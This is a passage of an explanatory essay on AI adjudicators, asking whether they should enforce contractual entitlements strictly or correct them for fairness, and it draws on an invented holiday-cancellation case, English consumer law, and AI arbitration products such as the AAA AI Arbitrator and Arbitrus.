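# AI adjudicators and existing entitlements: strict enforcement or fairness in dispute resolution

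## What disputes are about: entitlements, rules and equity

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a dispute between two parties, or drafts a decision for a human to approve. Automated systems already decide disputes, or help to settle them, on trading platforms, in arbitration and around small claims courts. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), transfer assets automatically when coded conditions are met. Whoever builds such a system has to decide whether it should enforce what a contract or database gives one side, or depart from it, when the record plainly favours that side but the result looks unfair.

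Lawyers were arguing over that choice long before there were computers, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it is theirs.

### Who decides, and what binds

In adjudication, a third party hears the dispute and imposes a decision. The standard example is a court, whose authority comes from the state, so a claimant can bring an unwilling defendant before it and the judgment binds them both. Arbitration also ends in a binding decision, but the arbitrator is a private person whose power comes from the parties' agreement. A mediator helps the parties towards a settlement but cannot impose one, so nothing binds them until they accept it. An AI mediator is an AI system that does the mediator's job. Negotiation, mediation or adjudication through a website or app is usually called online dispute resolution.

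A forum's mandate is the law or agreement that fixes what it may decide and by what test. Its source has practical consequences. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's main enforcer of consumer law. According to its guidance for businesses, *Unfair contract terms* (2026), a clause that forces a consumer into arbitration is automatically unfair when the claim is for £5,000 or less. The consumer can still choose arbitration once a dispute has arisen. A company therefore cannot make an AI arbitrator the final judge of its customers' small claims just by writing that into its terms.

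### A holiday booking

In an invented case under English law, a guest pays a letting company £900 for a flat through a platform whose terms give no refund to anyone who cancels within 14 days of arrival. She cancels four hours too late because she is in hospital. The company still has nearly two weeks to relet the flat, and does so for £850.

If the company keeps the guest's money, it takes £1,750 for a flat it had expected to let for £900. If it keeps £50 and refunds £850, it ends up with £900, the same as if she had turned up (leaving aside the trouble of reletting). If it refunds everything, it is £50 worse off.

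Ipsos Mori surveyed 2,000 people for a warning on holiday cancellations that the CMA issued in 2019, and 89% felt they should get all or most of their money back if the business resells their cancelled booking. This is evidence of what people expect, but it does not determine what the guest is entitled to under the contract or the law.

### Claims and duties

An entitlement is a claim that a rule, contract or record gives one party against another, such as a right to keep a payment. The classic analysis of such claims is *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, by the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913). Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, and proposed keeping it for claims that match a duty on somebody else. For example, "X has a right that Y stay off X's land" and "Y has a duty to X to stay off X's land" describe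 the same relation.

X may also walk on the land himself. Hohfeld called this a privilege, which means only that X has no duty to keep off. He called the ability to change legal relations by one's own choice a power, which an owner exercises by selling a watch.

In the holiday case, the guest's payment gave her a claim to the flat and put the company under a duty to provide it. She gave up that claim when she cancelled, and the dispute is about what she has in its place. If she now has a claim to £850, the company has a duty to repay £850. If she has no claim, the company has what is ordinarily called a right to keep the money. Hohfeld would have called it a privilege, because it is the absence of a duty to repay. The ordinary word "entitlement" covers both claims and privileges. An entitlement is always held against somebody, so an adjudicator cannot be generous to the guest without taking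 money from the company.

### When the holder can refuse

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) treated who holds an entitlement and how strongly the law protects it as separate decisions. A legal system first has to choose whose interest prevails, for instance a person who wants to make noise or a neighbour who wants silence. It then has to choose how to protect that interest.

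Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, the other side can take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent by paying a value that the state sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. An entitlement can also be inalienable, in which case the law forbids its holder to sell it. All three rules can apply to the same object. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a man's house against a private buyer, and a liability rule applies when the government takes it by compulsory purchase. If he is drunk or incompetent, he cannot sell it.

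The no-refund term works rather like a property rule, since the company may refuse to release the guest or do so on whatever terms it likes. A law that limits the company to recovering its losses works more like a liability rule, since the guest can cancel without permission by paying £50. The parties agree that the company had a valid booking, but disagree about which kind of protection the booking gets.

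The guest's protection against unfair terms resembles an inalienable entitlement. The CMA's *Holiday deposits and cancellation fees* (2019) explains that a business cannot enforce a term that a court considers unfair, even against a customer who agreed to it.

### The record and the law

The recorded entitlement is what the contract text, platform database or computer code shows as due to a party. For the letting company, that is £900. The legal entitlement is what the party is due under the law as a whole, including defences and rules against unfair terms. Mechanical enforcement means carrying out the recorded entitlement without checking whether it is correct or fair in the particular case. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, gives the hypothetical example of a red-light camera system that issues fines nobody can appeal and takes the money straight from the motorist's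 bank account. Such a system would be free of any individual judge's bias, but Pasquale objects that it only moves responsibility from judges and regulators to the people who write the code.

The gap between record and law existed before software. Hohfeld pointed out that people use "contract" to mean the parties' agreement and then, without noticing, the obligation that the law creates as a result. A signed document produced in court is only evidence of the events that created the obligation. Some of the facts that matter are negative, such as neither side having lied about something important, and a bookings database is unlikely to have a field for that. A record can also be wrong about the facts it does include. If the platform had logged the cancellation in the wrong time zone, the guest's four hours might disappear.

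Even an accurate record can differ from the legal entitlement, because courts can have legal grounds for refusing to enforce what people have agreed. Under English common law, courts will not enforce a clause to the extent that it is a penalty for breach. If a contract becomes impossible to perform through nobody's fault, it ends, and the customer can usually recover what they paid. The guest probably could not rely on this rule, since the flat was ready for her. Courts can also grant relief from forfeiture, for example by restoring a lease to a tenant who lost it for late rent and has since paid. That power mostly protects interests in property and would not obviously help someone who cancelled a holiday.

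Her best argument rests on section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, under which an unfair term in a consumer contract does not bind the consumer. A term is unfair only if it both tilts rights and obligations significantly against the consumer and does so "contrary to the requirement of good faith".

The CMA says that a holiday-let term similar to the company's, under which a customer who cancels at any time after confirmation gets nothing back, is unlikely to be fair. It also warns against cancellation charges that ignore the trader's ability to reduce its loss, for instance by finding another customer. But the company's term is milder than the CMA's example, because it applies only in the last 14 days, and courts have upheld some terms that look harsh. In one Scottish case, a customer who pulled out of a round-the-world yachting trip owed 75% of the price. The judge found this fair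 because the voyage needed a trained crew, replacements might be costly to recruit, and a clear table set out the charges. The UK Supreme Court also upheld a parking charge for overstaying a free two-hour limit, where the signs were clear and drivers could easily avoid paying. The letting company could argue much the same about its 14-day term. The guest could answer that a flat is easier to fill than a berth on a racing yacht, and cite the £850 the company received from reletting as evidence.

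That last argument is weaker than it looks, and so is any direct appeal to her illness. A court judges a term by the circumstances that existed when the parties agreed it, including problems they could have foreseen, and the reletting and the hospital stay both came later. The guest can still argue that a letting company knows, when it writes its terms, that some guests will fall ill and that it will relet some of the flats. A court accepted a similar argument about gyms when it held 12-month minimum memberships unfair where members could not leave even for medical reasons that stopped them using the gym. Unfair-terms law therefore tests how the term was drafted and makes no exception for a particular guest's hardship. If the term passes, the legal entitlement is £900, the same as the recorded one, and the rest of her complaint is about fairness alone.

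If the term fails, it drops out of the contract. A court cannot rewrite it to make it fair, and the trader should repay what the consumer paid under it. The company would then have only the rights that the general law gives it for a cancelled booking. Which?'s *Can I claim back a non-refundable deposit?*, a guide from the British consumer organisation, advises that a business can generally keep only enough to cover its actual losses, and typically cannot keep money for losses it can avoid by finding another customer. On that basis, the company could keep at most about £50.

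Gaps of this kind occur in ordinary business and sometimes involve large sums. *The not-so-fine print* (Montgomery, 2026) describes recent cases at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. One crypto firm's terms allowed storage fees that could exceed £40,000 a year, and it had charged inactive customers disproportionate amounts. It removed the term and paid redress. A financial adviser tried to charge a customer £800 for time spent handling that customer's own complaint, as its terms allowed. A travel insurer with unclear wording about what counted as a 12-hour delay paid £18,000 to customers whose claims it had wrongly denied. The firms went along with the regulator's views, and no court ruled on them. Still, a system that faithfully applied the crypto firm's terms would have continued to enforce the fees.

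Consumers often don't notice that a term is unfair, and the official notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* explain that parties do not always ask a court to consider the point. Section 71 of the Act therefore requires a court to consider whether a consumer term is fair even if neither party has raised the issue, as long as the court has enough legal and factual material to do so. The duty covers court proceedings, not a platform's refund tool, so the guest might get a fairness check from a judge without asking for one, but none from the platform unless its designers had built one in.

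### Rules, standards and equity

The booking dispute involves both a rule and a standard. A rule fixes the result in advance, as the 14-day limit does, while a standard, such as "a reasonable time" or the good-faith test, leaves it to judgement. Rules take more work to write well than standards but less to apply. They are also easier to put into software. Pasquale observes that code is meant to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility found in much legal language, and expects most attempts to rewrite law as code to fail for that reason.

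Judges differ in how they handle both. Formalism means deciding by the applicable rule alone, without regard to sympathy, policy or the justice of the result. Realism is the view that judges also respond, and perhaps should respond, to considerations outside the formal law. A formalist judge can still find against the letting company by striking out the term under section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act*, because the Act is formal law too. The two approaches diverge if the term survives that test and the guest's only remaining argument is that she was in hospital.

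Equity means correcting a general rule when applying it to a particular case would be unjust, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. The word also names the body of English law that grew out of such corrections and gave rise to relief from forfeiture.

There are three main answers to what an AI adjudicator should do with the guest's £900. It could enforce the entitlement and let the company keep the money, because the terms provide for that and she missed the deadline. It could weigh fairness and return most of the money, because she was in hospital and the company lost only £50. Or it could do whichever of these its mandate authorises, so the result would depend on whether the dispute went to the platform, an arbitrator or a court.

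## Automated dispute resolution in use today

The guest with the cancelled booking could take her complaint to the platform, an arbitrator, or a public tribunal or court. The share of the work done by software varies among these and is largest on trading platforms.

### eBay and PayPal

On eBay, a buyer opens a dispute by choosing from a short list of problems, mainly that the item never arrived or does not match its listing. Software passes the complaint to the seller, who has a few days to send proof of delivery, offer a refund or accept a return. Many complaints end at this stage. If the two sides still disagree, the buyer can ask eBay to step in, and eBay decides under its own Money Back Guarantee, relying mostly on the listing, the messages and the courier's tracking data. When the tracking shows no delivery and the seller has no answer, a refund can go through without anyone exercising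 judgement. The losing side can appeal by sending more evidence, but eBay also decides the appeal.

PayPal runs a similar process for payments and freezes the disputed money in the seller's account while the case is open. Its decisions are effective because it already controls the money, under terms the seller accepted on joining, while a shopper who wins in court still has to collect from the trader. A seller who thinks PayPal got it wrong can still sue, but hardly anyone will do that over a £40 pair of shoes, so for small sums the platform's policy usually matters more than the law of sale.

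Writers on online dispute resolution often repeat that eBay and PayPal handle 60 million disputes a year, and that software closes about 90% of them unaided. Both numbers come from Colin Rule, who ran the two companies' dispute systems from 2003 to 2011, so they are an insider's count and more than a decade old. They also include complaints that buyer and seller settled between themselves after the software put them in touch, which makes them better evidence of how many disputes the systems handled than of how often the right party got the money.

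### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a US non-profit that administers arbitrations and keeps a roster of private arbitrators. In November 2025, it opened its AI Arbitrator to real cases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes this as the first time a major arbitral institution had deployed an AI tool that generates awards (arbitrators' decisions).

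The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator takes only two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents. These cases have no live witnesses, so the AI never has to judge whether one seems honest. According to the association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), developers trained the tool on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* puts the training material at more than 1,500 cases. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association answered "not yet" to the question of whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases.

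The procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), with more detail in its online guide, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. Both sides have to accept the AI-led process. If the respondent refuses but the contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator.
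2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the claimant can reply. Each submission has a deadline of ten business days.
3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them.
4. The AI sets out the key issues for a human arbitrator to edit. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs and issues it.

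The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes that arbitrator and the AI appoints another.

The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. A builder could catch a misread invoice at the third step, but if the AI read the invoice correctly and drew a bad conclusion from it, the builder would not find out until the award was final. The human arbitrator can then fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors but cannot reopen the decision on the claims. A court probably won't correct the mistake either. David Horton, a law professor interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), explains that US courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and generally cannot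 examine the reasoning. Horton doubts that even an invented citation would be enough by itself to overturn an award.

So one human reviewer provides nearly all the protection against a bad draft, and the AAA has described that reviewer's job in different ways. Under its rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews, validates and finalises. On its website, the AAA says that the tool makes no decisions on its own and that a human always decides the outcome. But in LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025), the AAA's technology chief, Diana Didia, said, "The AI is issuing an award", which the human validates and signs.

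These descriptions matter less than how closely the arbitrator checks the draft. In *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 commentary from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a supporter of the project acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the AI's work, but replies that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of the first few cases, but it is a poor reason to expect vigilance once the tool is routine. Saving time also creates some pressure to check less closely. LawNext reported that arbitrators who tested the system told the AAA they got through case materials 30 to 50% faster than usual. Presumably, part of that gain came from relying on the AI's summaries.

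The AAA advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and delivers decisions 20–25% sooner. In October 2025, before the tool had opened to real cases, the AAA gave nearly the same figures as results of early testing. It has also claimed that the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a time saving of 40–50%, about twice the advertised figure. Real cases could not have shown by March 2026 which figure was right. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had issued no award by then, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that many lawyers liked the idea but were reluctant to be the first to use it.

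In June, there was still no public sign of an award. *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), explained the tool again that month and mentioned no decided case. But the AAA keeps case materials confidential, so a first award could have passed unnoticed.

The AAA nevertheless plans to widen the tool's scope and expects it to eventually cover consumer and employment disputes, where one side has usually written the contract. Horton (2024) argues that companies and arbitration providers have strong financial incentives to automate some decisions, because AI is cheap to run and works well on the simple debt-collection and employment claims that businesses already send to arbitration.

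The AAA's rules don't specify what test the AI Arbitrator should apply to a harsh contract term. They neither require it to follow the strict law nor authorise it to decide based on fairness. In its published answers, the AAA describes the AI as applying the law and the human as checking its output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness", but doesn't explain what happens when those conflict. The AI's training may determine the test in practice. If the AAA's arbitrators have usually enforced strict notice deadlines in building contracts, a system trained on their awards will probably do so too.

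The AI and the human may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions, so a party who doesn't argue that a term is unfair can't count on anyone else to raise the point. In a consumer case, section 71 of the *Consumer Rights Act* would require an English court to consider it even if neither party raised it.

### The Resolution Simulator

In March 2026 the AAA released a second product based on the same technology, the Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's submissions and produces a non-binding simulated decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Before filing a claim, a company can use it to see how the claim might go, or it can use it to decide what settlement to accept. The simulator started with construction disputes, and the law firm Dechert expected it to cover commercial disputes from June.

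According to Quinn Emanuel, the AAA hopes that trying the simulator will make lawyers less wary of the AI Arbitrator. Unlike the AI Arbitrator, the simulator uses only what one side chooses to give it, so a letting company that left out the reletting would get a prediction that did not reflect the actual dispute. The simulator may still affect outcomes more than the AI Arbitrator in the short run, because a party can use it without anyone's consent and it would mostly influence settlements.

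### Arbitrus

Fortuna Arbitration, an American start-up, launched Arbitrus in February 2025. LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025) reported that the company promised a full replacement for human arbitrators that would decide cases within 72 hours and cut the average cost from $100,000 to $10,000.

The founders of Arbitrus explain its purpose in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), which is part legal theory and part sales pitch. They write that formalists fear unpredictability most and argue that human arbitrators make it worse. They complain that arbitrators from an industry often care more about the norms of their profession than about the plain text of the contract. Arbitrus is meant to stick to the text.

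The people selling Arbitrus designed a test of 100 hypothetical disputes and graded its opinions themselves. They found no invented material, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the point. That is a good result for early 2025, when language models often fabricated citations. But the test was not independent, and none of the three measures establishes whether the right side won, since an opinion can cite real and relevant cases and still get the dispute wrong. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that Arbitrus performs "just as well as human arbitrators".

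According to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025), the arbitration service first has a group of classification models vote on the basic outcome. Language models then write the legal reasoning, and another system checks the response. If the process runs in that order, the written reasons may not be what produced the result, and a party who reads them to find a mistake could be looking in the wrong place.

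The company's rules are more cautious than its advertising. Under version 1.1 of the rules (Fortuna Arbitration, 2025), Arbitrus manages the exchange of evidence, runs a written hearing and decides the case, but a human agent must sign the award on its behalf. The company may have a human review any ruling before the parties see it, and must do so for some early rulings, such as dismissals. Signing does not require the agent to have considered the case. The signature may still have legal value, since *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) concludes that an award made with no human involvement would not be enforceable under US federal arbitration law.

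The flat $10,000 fee in the founders' paper doesn't match the rules either. A business with a claim of up to $75,000 pays $2,500 to file, and the loser normally pays another $2,500 at the end. For claims above $500,000, the closing fee can reach $250,000. For consumers with claims of up to $75,000, the filing and closing fees are $225 each.

The remedies clause in Arbitrus's rules is surprising for a product built on formalist ideas. It lets Arbitrus grant any relief that "the arbitrator deems just and equitable", within the scope of the parties' agreement. The rules define "arbitrator" as a human, so read literally, the clause has a person decide what is just and equitable and the AI grant it. This may just be loose drafting, since the company acknowledges modelling its rules on industry practice. Either way, the clause covers the choice of remedy and gives Arbitrus no clear permission to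 disregard a valid term when deciding who is liable.

A losing party can appeal to a human, but only by showing that Arbitrus broke the procedural rules, made something up, relied on law irrelevant to the dispute or cited sources unconnected to its claims. In one of the company's examples, Arbitrus relies on a video of somebody breaking a vase, although the person's face is obscured. The losing party can't appeal on the ground that the video proves too little. Even when an appeal succeeds, the human can correct the award or order a retrial but cannot reverse Arbitrus on the merits. The company justifies allowing appeals by conceding that AI can be "effective at scale but insufficient for personalized justice", so it is odd that a party can't appeal on the ground that the result was unjust.

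Fortuna also sells predictions of how Arbitrus would rule, to one or both parties, before anyone files a case. The company may later be paid to handle the same dispute, as the AAA may be after a party uses its simulator.

### Public tribunals and courts

Public forums have automated much less of the decision itself. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, handles disputes almost entirely online, including small claims and disputes in apartment buildings. In its best-known software, the Solution Explorer, people answer questions about their problem and get legal information, template letters and the right application form. The software follows pathways that experts wrote in advance and does not decide disputes. If the parties can't settle, with or without help from the tribunal's staff, a human tribunal member reads their evidence and arguments and gives a written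 decision. The tribunal's mandate is to apply "principles of law and fairness", and a party can ask the province's Supreme Court to review the decision.

England's online service for money claims automates the paperwork. Claimants fill in a form, and the system issues the claim, notifies the defendant and tracks the deadlines. If the defendant contests the claim and the case doesn't settle, a judge decides it under the ordinary law, including the law on unfair terms.

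If the defendant doesn't respond in time, the claimant can ask for a default judgment in their favour. When the claim is for a fixed sum of money, this is an administrative step, and no judge considers the merits. A defendant who later finds out about the judgment can ask a judge to set it aside.

The private AI systems are stricter with claimants on this point than the court is. Fortuna's rules forbid an award based only on the other side's absence, so the party who turns up still has to provide evidence. The AAA's process also continues if the respondent doesn't reply, but the AI drafts its award from the claimant's submissions. If there aren't any, the AAA closes the case unless the respondent has a counterclaim.

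### Which systems can depart from the record

Suppose each of these forums could hear the guest's case, and everyone agreed that she had cancelled four hours late.

On a platform built like eBay's, she would struggle to describe her complaint. The flat was available and matched its listing, so neither main category fits, and the software's designers would have had no reason to include a question about the hospital. The platform could write an exception for illness into its policy, or an employee could refund her out of goodwill. Otherwise, the software would apply the no-refund term.

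A default judgment can depart from the record by accident. If the claimant sued for £850 and the company missed the deadline, she could win without anyone reading the terms. The same procedure would work against her if she had never paid and the company sued for its £900 while she was still in hospital. In a contested claim, an English judge could refuse to enforce the term if it were legally unfair, but not just because she was ill. She would have more to argue before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, whose members must consider fairness as well as law, though that does not clearly allow them to ignore a valid contract.

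The AAA's human arbitrator can rewrite any part of the draft, so in practice the arbitrator can order a refund. A party seeking a refund would have to argue for it in her submissions, and the arbitrator would have to be willing to overrule a draft based on how earlier arbitrators decided.

Arbitrus could use the clause on just and equitable remedies to refund part of her money, although its founders are selling it on the promise that it will stick to the text. If it held her to the deadline, she could not appeal for unfairness. Arbitrus would have followed its procedure, invented nothing and cited relevant law, and the human hearing any appeal would have no power to order a refund.

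## The case for enforcing entitlements as they stand

On the strict view, an adjudicator gives each side what the existing rules give it and leaves any change to the people with authority to make one. Someone can feel sorry for the guest in hospital and still think an adjudicator should hold her to the deadline. In the more defensible version of this view, the adjudicator enforces the legal entitlement, including any defences and consumer protections that the contract leaves out. A cruder version, popular with some supporters of smart contracts, treats the code as the whole agreement.

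### Following a rule that gives the wrong answer

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made this argument in a book, *Playing by the Rules*, and in several articles. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation with a purpose behind it. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some responsible 15-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Schauer uses the term "particularistic decision-making" for an official treating the age as a rough guide and licensing any 15-year-old who seems mature enough. In his sense, an official follows the rule only by treating the age limit as a reason to refuse even the mature 15-year-old.

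By that definition, a no-refund term that gives way whenever a refund seems fairer is only a rule of thumb. Schauer acknowledges in *Formalism* (1988) that rules taken more seriously than this "doom decisionmaking to mediocrity by mandating the inaccessibility of excellence". He points out that people admire Solomon for finding the right answer to one dispute, not for following rules. Defenders of strict enforcement therefore need to explain why an adjudicator should sometimes knowingly accept a worse result.

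One reason is that people plan around rules. A letting company that expects to keep the payment when a guest cancels late can charge less for the flat, and a guest who wants flexibility can pay more for a refundable booking or buy insurance. If an adjudicator refunds guests who chose the cheaper option, those guests get the flexibility that others paid for, and the company will probably raise its prices.

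*Formalism* explains how exceptions undermine this kind of planning, using the example of a statue of a truck in a park that bans vehicles. Almost anyone can tell whether something is a vehicle. But if an official may also ask whether a particular vehicle offends the rule's purpose, people have to guess whether the official will think the purpose is quiet, clean air or fewer accidents. Even an official who picks a sensible purpose may misjudge whether the vehicle offends it.

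Still, Schauer thinks people often overstate the value of predictability, and the booking case supports his view. The company plans for cancellations across hundreds of bookings, but a guest who books one holiday does not expect to be in hospital the week before it.

Rules also help similar cases end the same way. Suppose two guests fall equally ill and cancel equally late, but one writes a moving letter and the other writes a single line. Under the no-refund term, both lose £900. But the term also treats the guest in hospital the same as a guest who found a cheaper flat, and many people would say those cases are not similar. So the rule guarantees only that differences it doesn't mention, such as how well somebody writes, won't affect the result.

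The argument from limited knowledge is stronger. Schauer stresses that rules are for imperfect decision-makers, and that it hardly makes sense to ask what rules an ideal one would need. Suppose a no-refund term gives the wrong result in 50 of every 1,000 late cancellations. An adjudicator that can make exceptions corrects 40 of those and misses 10. If it also wrongly excuses 10% of the other 950 guests, it makes 95 new mistakes, for a total of 105, compared with 50 if it had followed the term every time.

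These numbers are invented, and the argument fails with some others. If the adjudicator wrongly excused only 4% of the 950, it would make 48 mistakes in total and do slightly better than the rule. The case for strictness is therefore strongest when the rule is usually right and exceptions are hard to identify. A more capable AI should make fewer reasoning mistakes, but it may still be unable to tell whether a hospital letter is genuine from the letter alone.

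The last reason concerns authority, and it would apply even to an adjudicator that never made a mistake. Schauer writes in *Formalism* that even if a university's philosophy department would make better moral decisions for the United States than the public does, it is still plausible that the public should make them. In consumer contracts, Parliament has decided which terms do not bind a customer, and within those limits the parties choose their own. An adjudicator that refuses to enforce a valid term because it judges the result to be bad is taking a decision that belongs to Parliament or the parties.

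### When the adjudicator is software

The argument from authority is stronger against an AI adjudicator, partly because of scale. A human arbitrator's odd idea of fairness does damage only in that arbitrator's cases, and colleagues will often disagree with it. A platform that relies on one model applies the same idea of fairness to every dispute. On a platform with 60 million disputes a year, the old figure for eBay and PayPal together, a model that wrongly overrode the terms in 1% of cases would send money to the wrong side 600,000 times a year. Nobody elected the model or its developers, and the standard of fairness it applies may not be written down anywhere.

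But harsh terms, such as the crypto firm's storage fees, also operate at scale, and the lawyers who write them are unelected. Supporters of strict enforcement can answer this objection only if they mean enforcing the full law. A regulator could read the crypto firm's term, object to it and get it removed. A model's tendency to side with articulate buyers is harder to correct, because somebody first has to notice the pattern and there is no clause to remove.

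Litigants would also adapt. *Formalism* points out that the weight a legal system gives to literal meaning affects whether it is worth litigating against that meaning. Under a strict no-refund term, the guest's illness makes no difference, so nobody gains by inventing one. Once an AI adjudicator starts giving refunds for illness, guests will learn which illnesses qualify and can use a chatbot to write the letter.

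A litigant with access to the adjudicator's model could try different versions of a hard-luck story until one succeeded, which isn't possible with a human judge. Fortuna already sells predictions of how Arbitrus would rule. Strict rules reduce the number of facts worth lying about, though a buyer can still falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. The risk depends on how easily sympathy sways the model, and in some experiments language models have followed the law more closely than human judges.

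In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that if software produces good enough judgments, it should not matter whether it reasons as a judge does. He proposes testing a program against, for example, ten average human performers, with a panel of experts evaluating all the work without knowing which is the machine's. For judging, the panel would assess whether each written opinion persuades them that the result is correct. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's, Volokh would eventually let it decide cases itself, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's drafts once the associate becomes a partner.

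Volokh thinks the main advantage of an AI judge over a human judge with AI assistance is that it would be free from human prejudices. His examples include favouring good-looking people, lawyers who are friends of the judge, and litigants with sympathetic but legally irrelevant life stories. Strict enforcement requires removing that last prejudice. He also suggests checking for bias by giving the program the same case twice with a witness's demographic details changed. A developer could test for sympathy in a similar way, by adding a hospital stay to a case where it is legally irrelevant.

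However, Volokh argues for AI judges in general, whether strict or lenient. If the panel wants compassionate decisions, he says, it can score the opinions for compassion, and the machine may still win. The panel could also reward sympathy unintentionally. Volokh cites research by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, which found that judges' feelings about litigants often influence their decisions in ways the law does not authorise. If retired judges with the same weakness sit on the panel, a program could pass by appealing to their feelings.

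It is also hard to decide when to promote the software. Volokh would take it as a good sign if human judges almost never had to revise an AI's drafts, and the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator will generate this kind of evidence. But arbitrators who sign whatever the AI gives them will also make very few revisions, so a blind test would be better evidence than a low revision rate.

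Volokh expects arbitration to be the testing ground, and suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and the right answers to them. They would probably agree easily about a parcel that never arrived, but to agree on the booking case they would have to settle how strict the adjudicator should be.

### What rules and standards cost

Strict rules have also been easier to apply. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as largely a matter of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write than standards but less work to use, both for adjudicators and for people trying to find out how the law applies to them.

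Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply in each case, and a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. Over *N* cases, the rule costs *R* + *rN* and the standard costs *S* + *sN*. As long as *s* is greater than *r*, the rule is cheaper when

*N* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a rule costs £100,000 to write and £5 per case to apply, while a standard costs £10,000 to write and £50 per case to apply. The rule costs £90,000 more at the start but saves £45 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 2,000 cases. If AI cuts the cost of applying the standard to £6 per case, the rule saves only £1 per case and becomes cheaper only after 90,000 cases.

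| Number of cases | Rule | Standard at £50 per case | Standard at £6 per case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | £105,000 | £60,000 | £16,000 |
| 10,000 | £150,000 | £510,000 | £70,000 |
| 1,000,000 | £5,100,000 | £50,010,000 | £6,010,000 |

A platform with a million disputes would still save money by using the rule, but the saving would fall from about £45 million to less than £1 million. The platform could easily decide that fairer results were worth the difference. The standard would now be cheaper for a trade association with 10,000 disputes.

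AI could make rules cheaper to apply too. If it also cut the cost of applying the rule from £5 to £1, the threshold would drop from 90,000 cases to 18,000. The threshold depends on how far each cost falls, and standards have more room to get cheaper because judgement has been the expensive part. The formula also leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, so an adjudicator that applies a standard for £6 but often gets it wrong may not save money overall.

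A defender of strict enforcement could still argue that people need to know their legal position before they act. *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, a Law & Liberty article, describes how Montana replaced a numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The change led to a lot of litigation, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of what they had to do. The article suggests that an app could now predict what a court would consider reasonable, given the road, the weather and the time of day. Drivers would then have notice without a fixed limit.

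Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, go further and predict that choosing between the two will become unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands covering all possible scenarios. A person facing a legal choice would receive the one command that fitted the circumstances, called a micro-directive. Instead of a 14-day limit, the guest might get a message that cancelling by six o'clock would cost £40 and waiting until tomorrow would cost £90, based on current demand for the flat. This would combine the clarity of a rule with a standard's sensitivity to circumstances, and a strict adjudicator could simply enforce the message.

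The system could be imperfect and still be an improvement. Coglianese argues in *Moving Toward Personalized Law* that law tailored to individuals only has to do better than the imperfect general rules now in force.

But somebody would still have to choose the goal. The guest would pay about £50 if the goal was to cover the company's losses, but she might pay nothing if it was to protect people who could not have cancelled sooner. More data about her or the flat would not settle which goal is right. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) makes a related criticism of Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity*, which foresees a legal system with an immediate answer to practically any question. He argues that such a system would move discretion into the choice of data, thresholds and exceptions. Whoever decided whether the booking system recorded hospital admissions would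 be deciding part of the guest's case. Markou accepts that the present legal system is slow, expensive and unequal, but he thinks ordinary people have even less access to the procurement deals and vendor relationships behind legal software than to litigation.

A micro-directive sent on the day of the deadline also cannot take account of a reletting a week later, and it is little use to someone too ill to read it. An adjudicator would still have to decide whether to enforce it against her, which is much the same question as before.

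### Rules that fit badly and contracts with gaps

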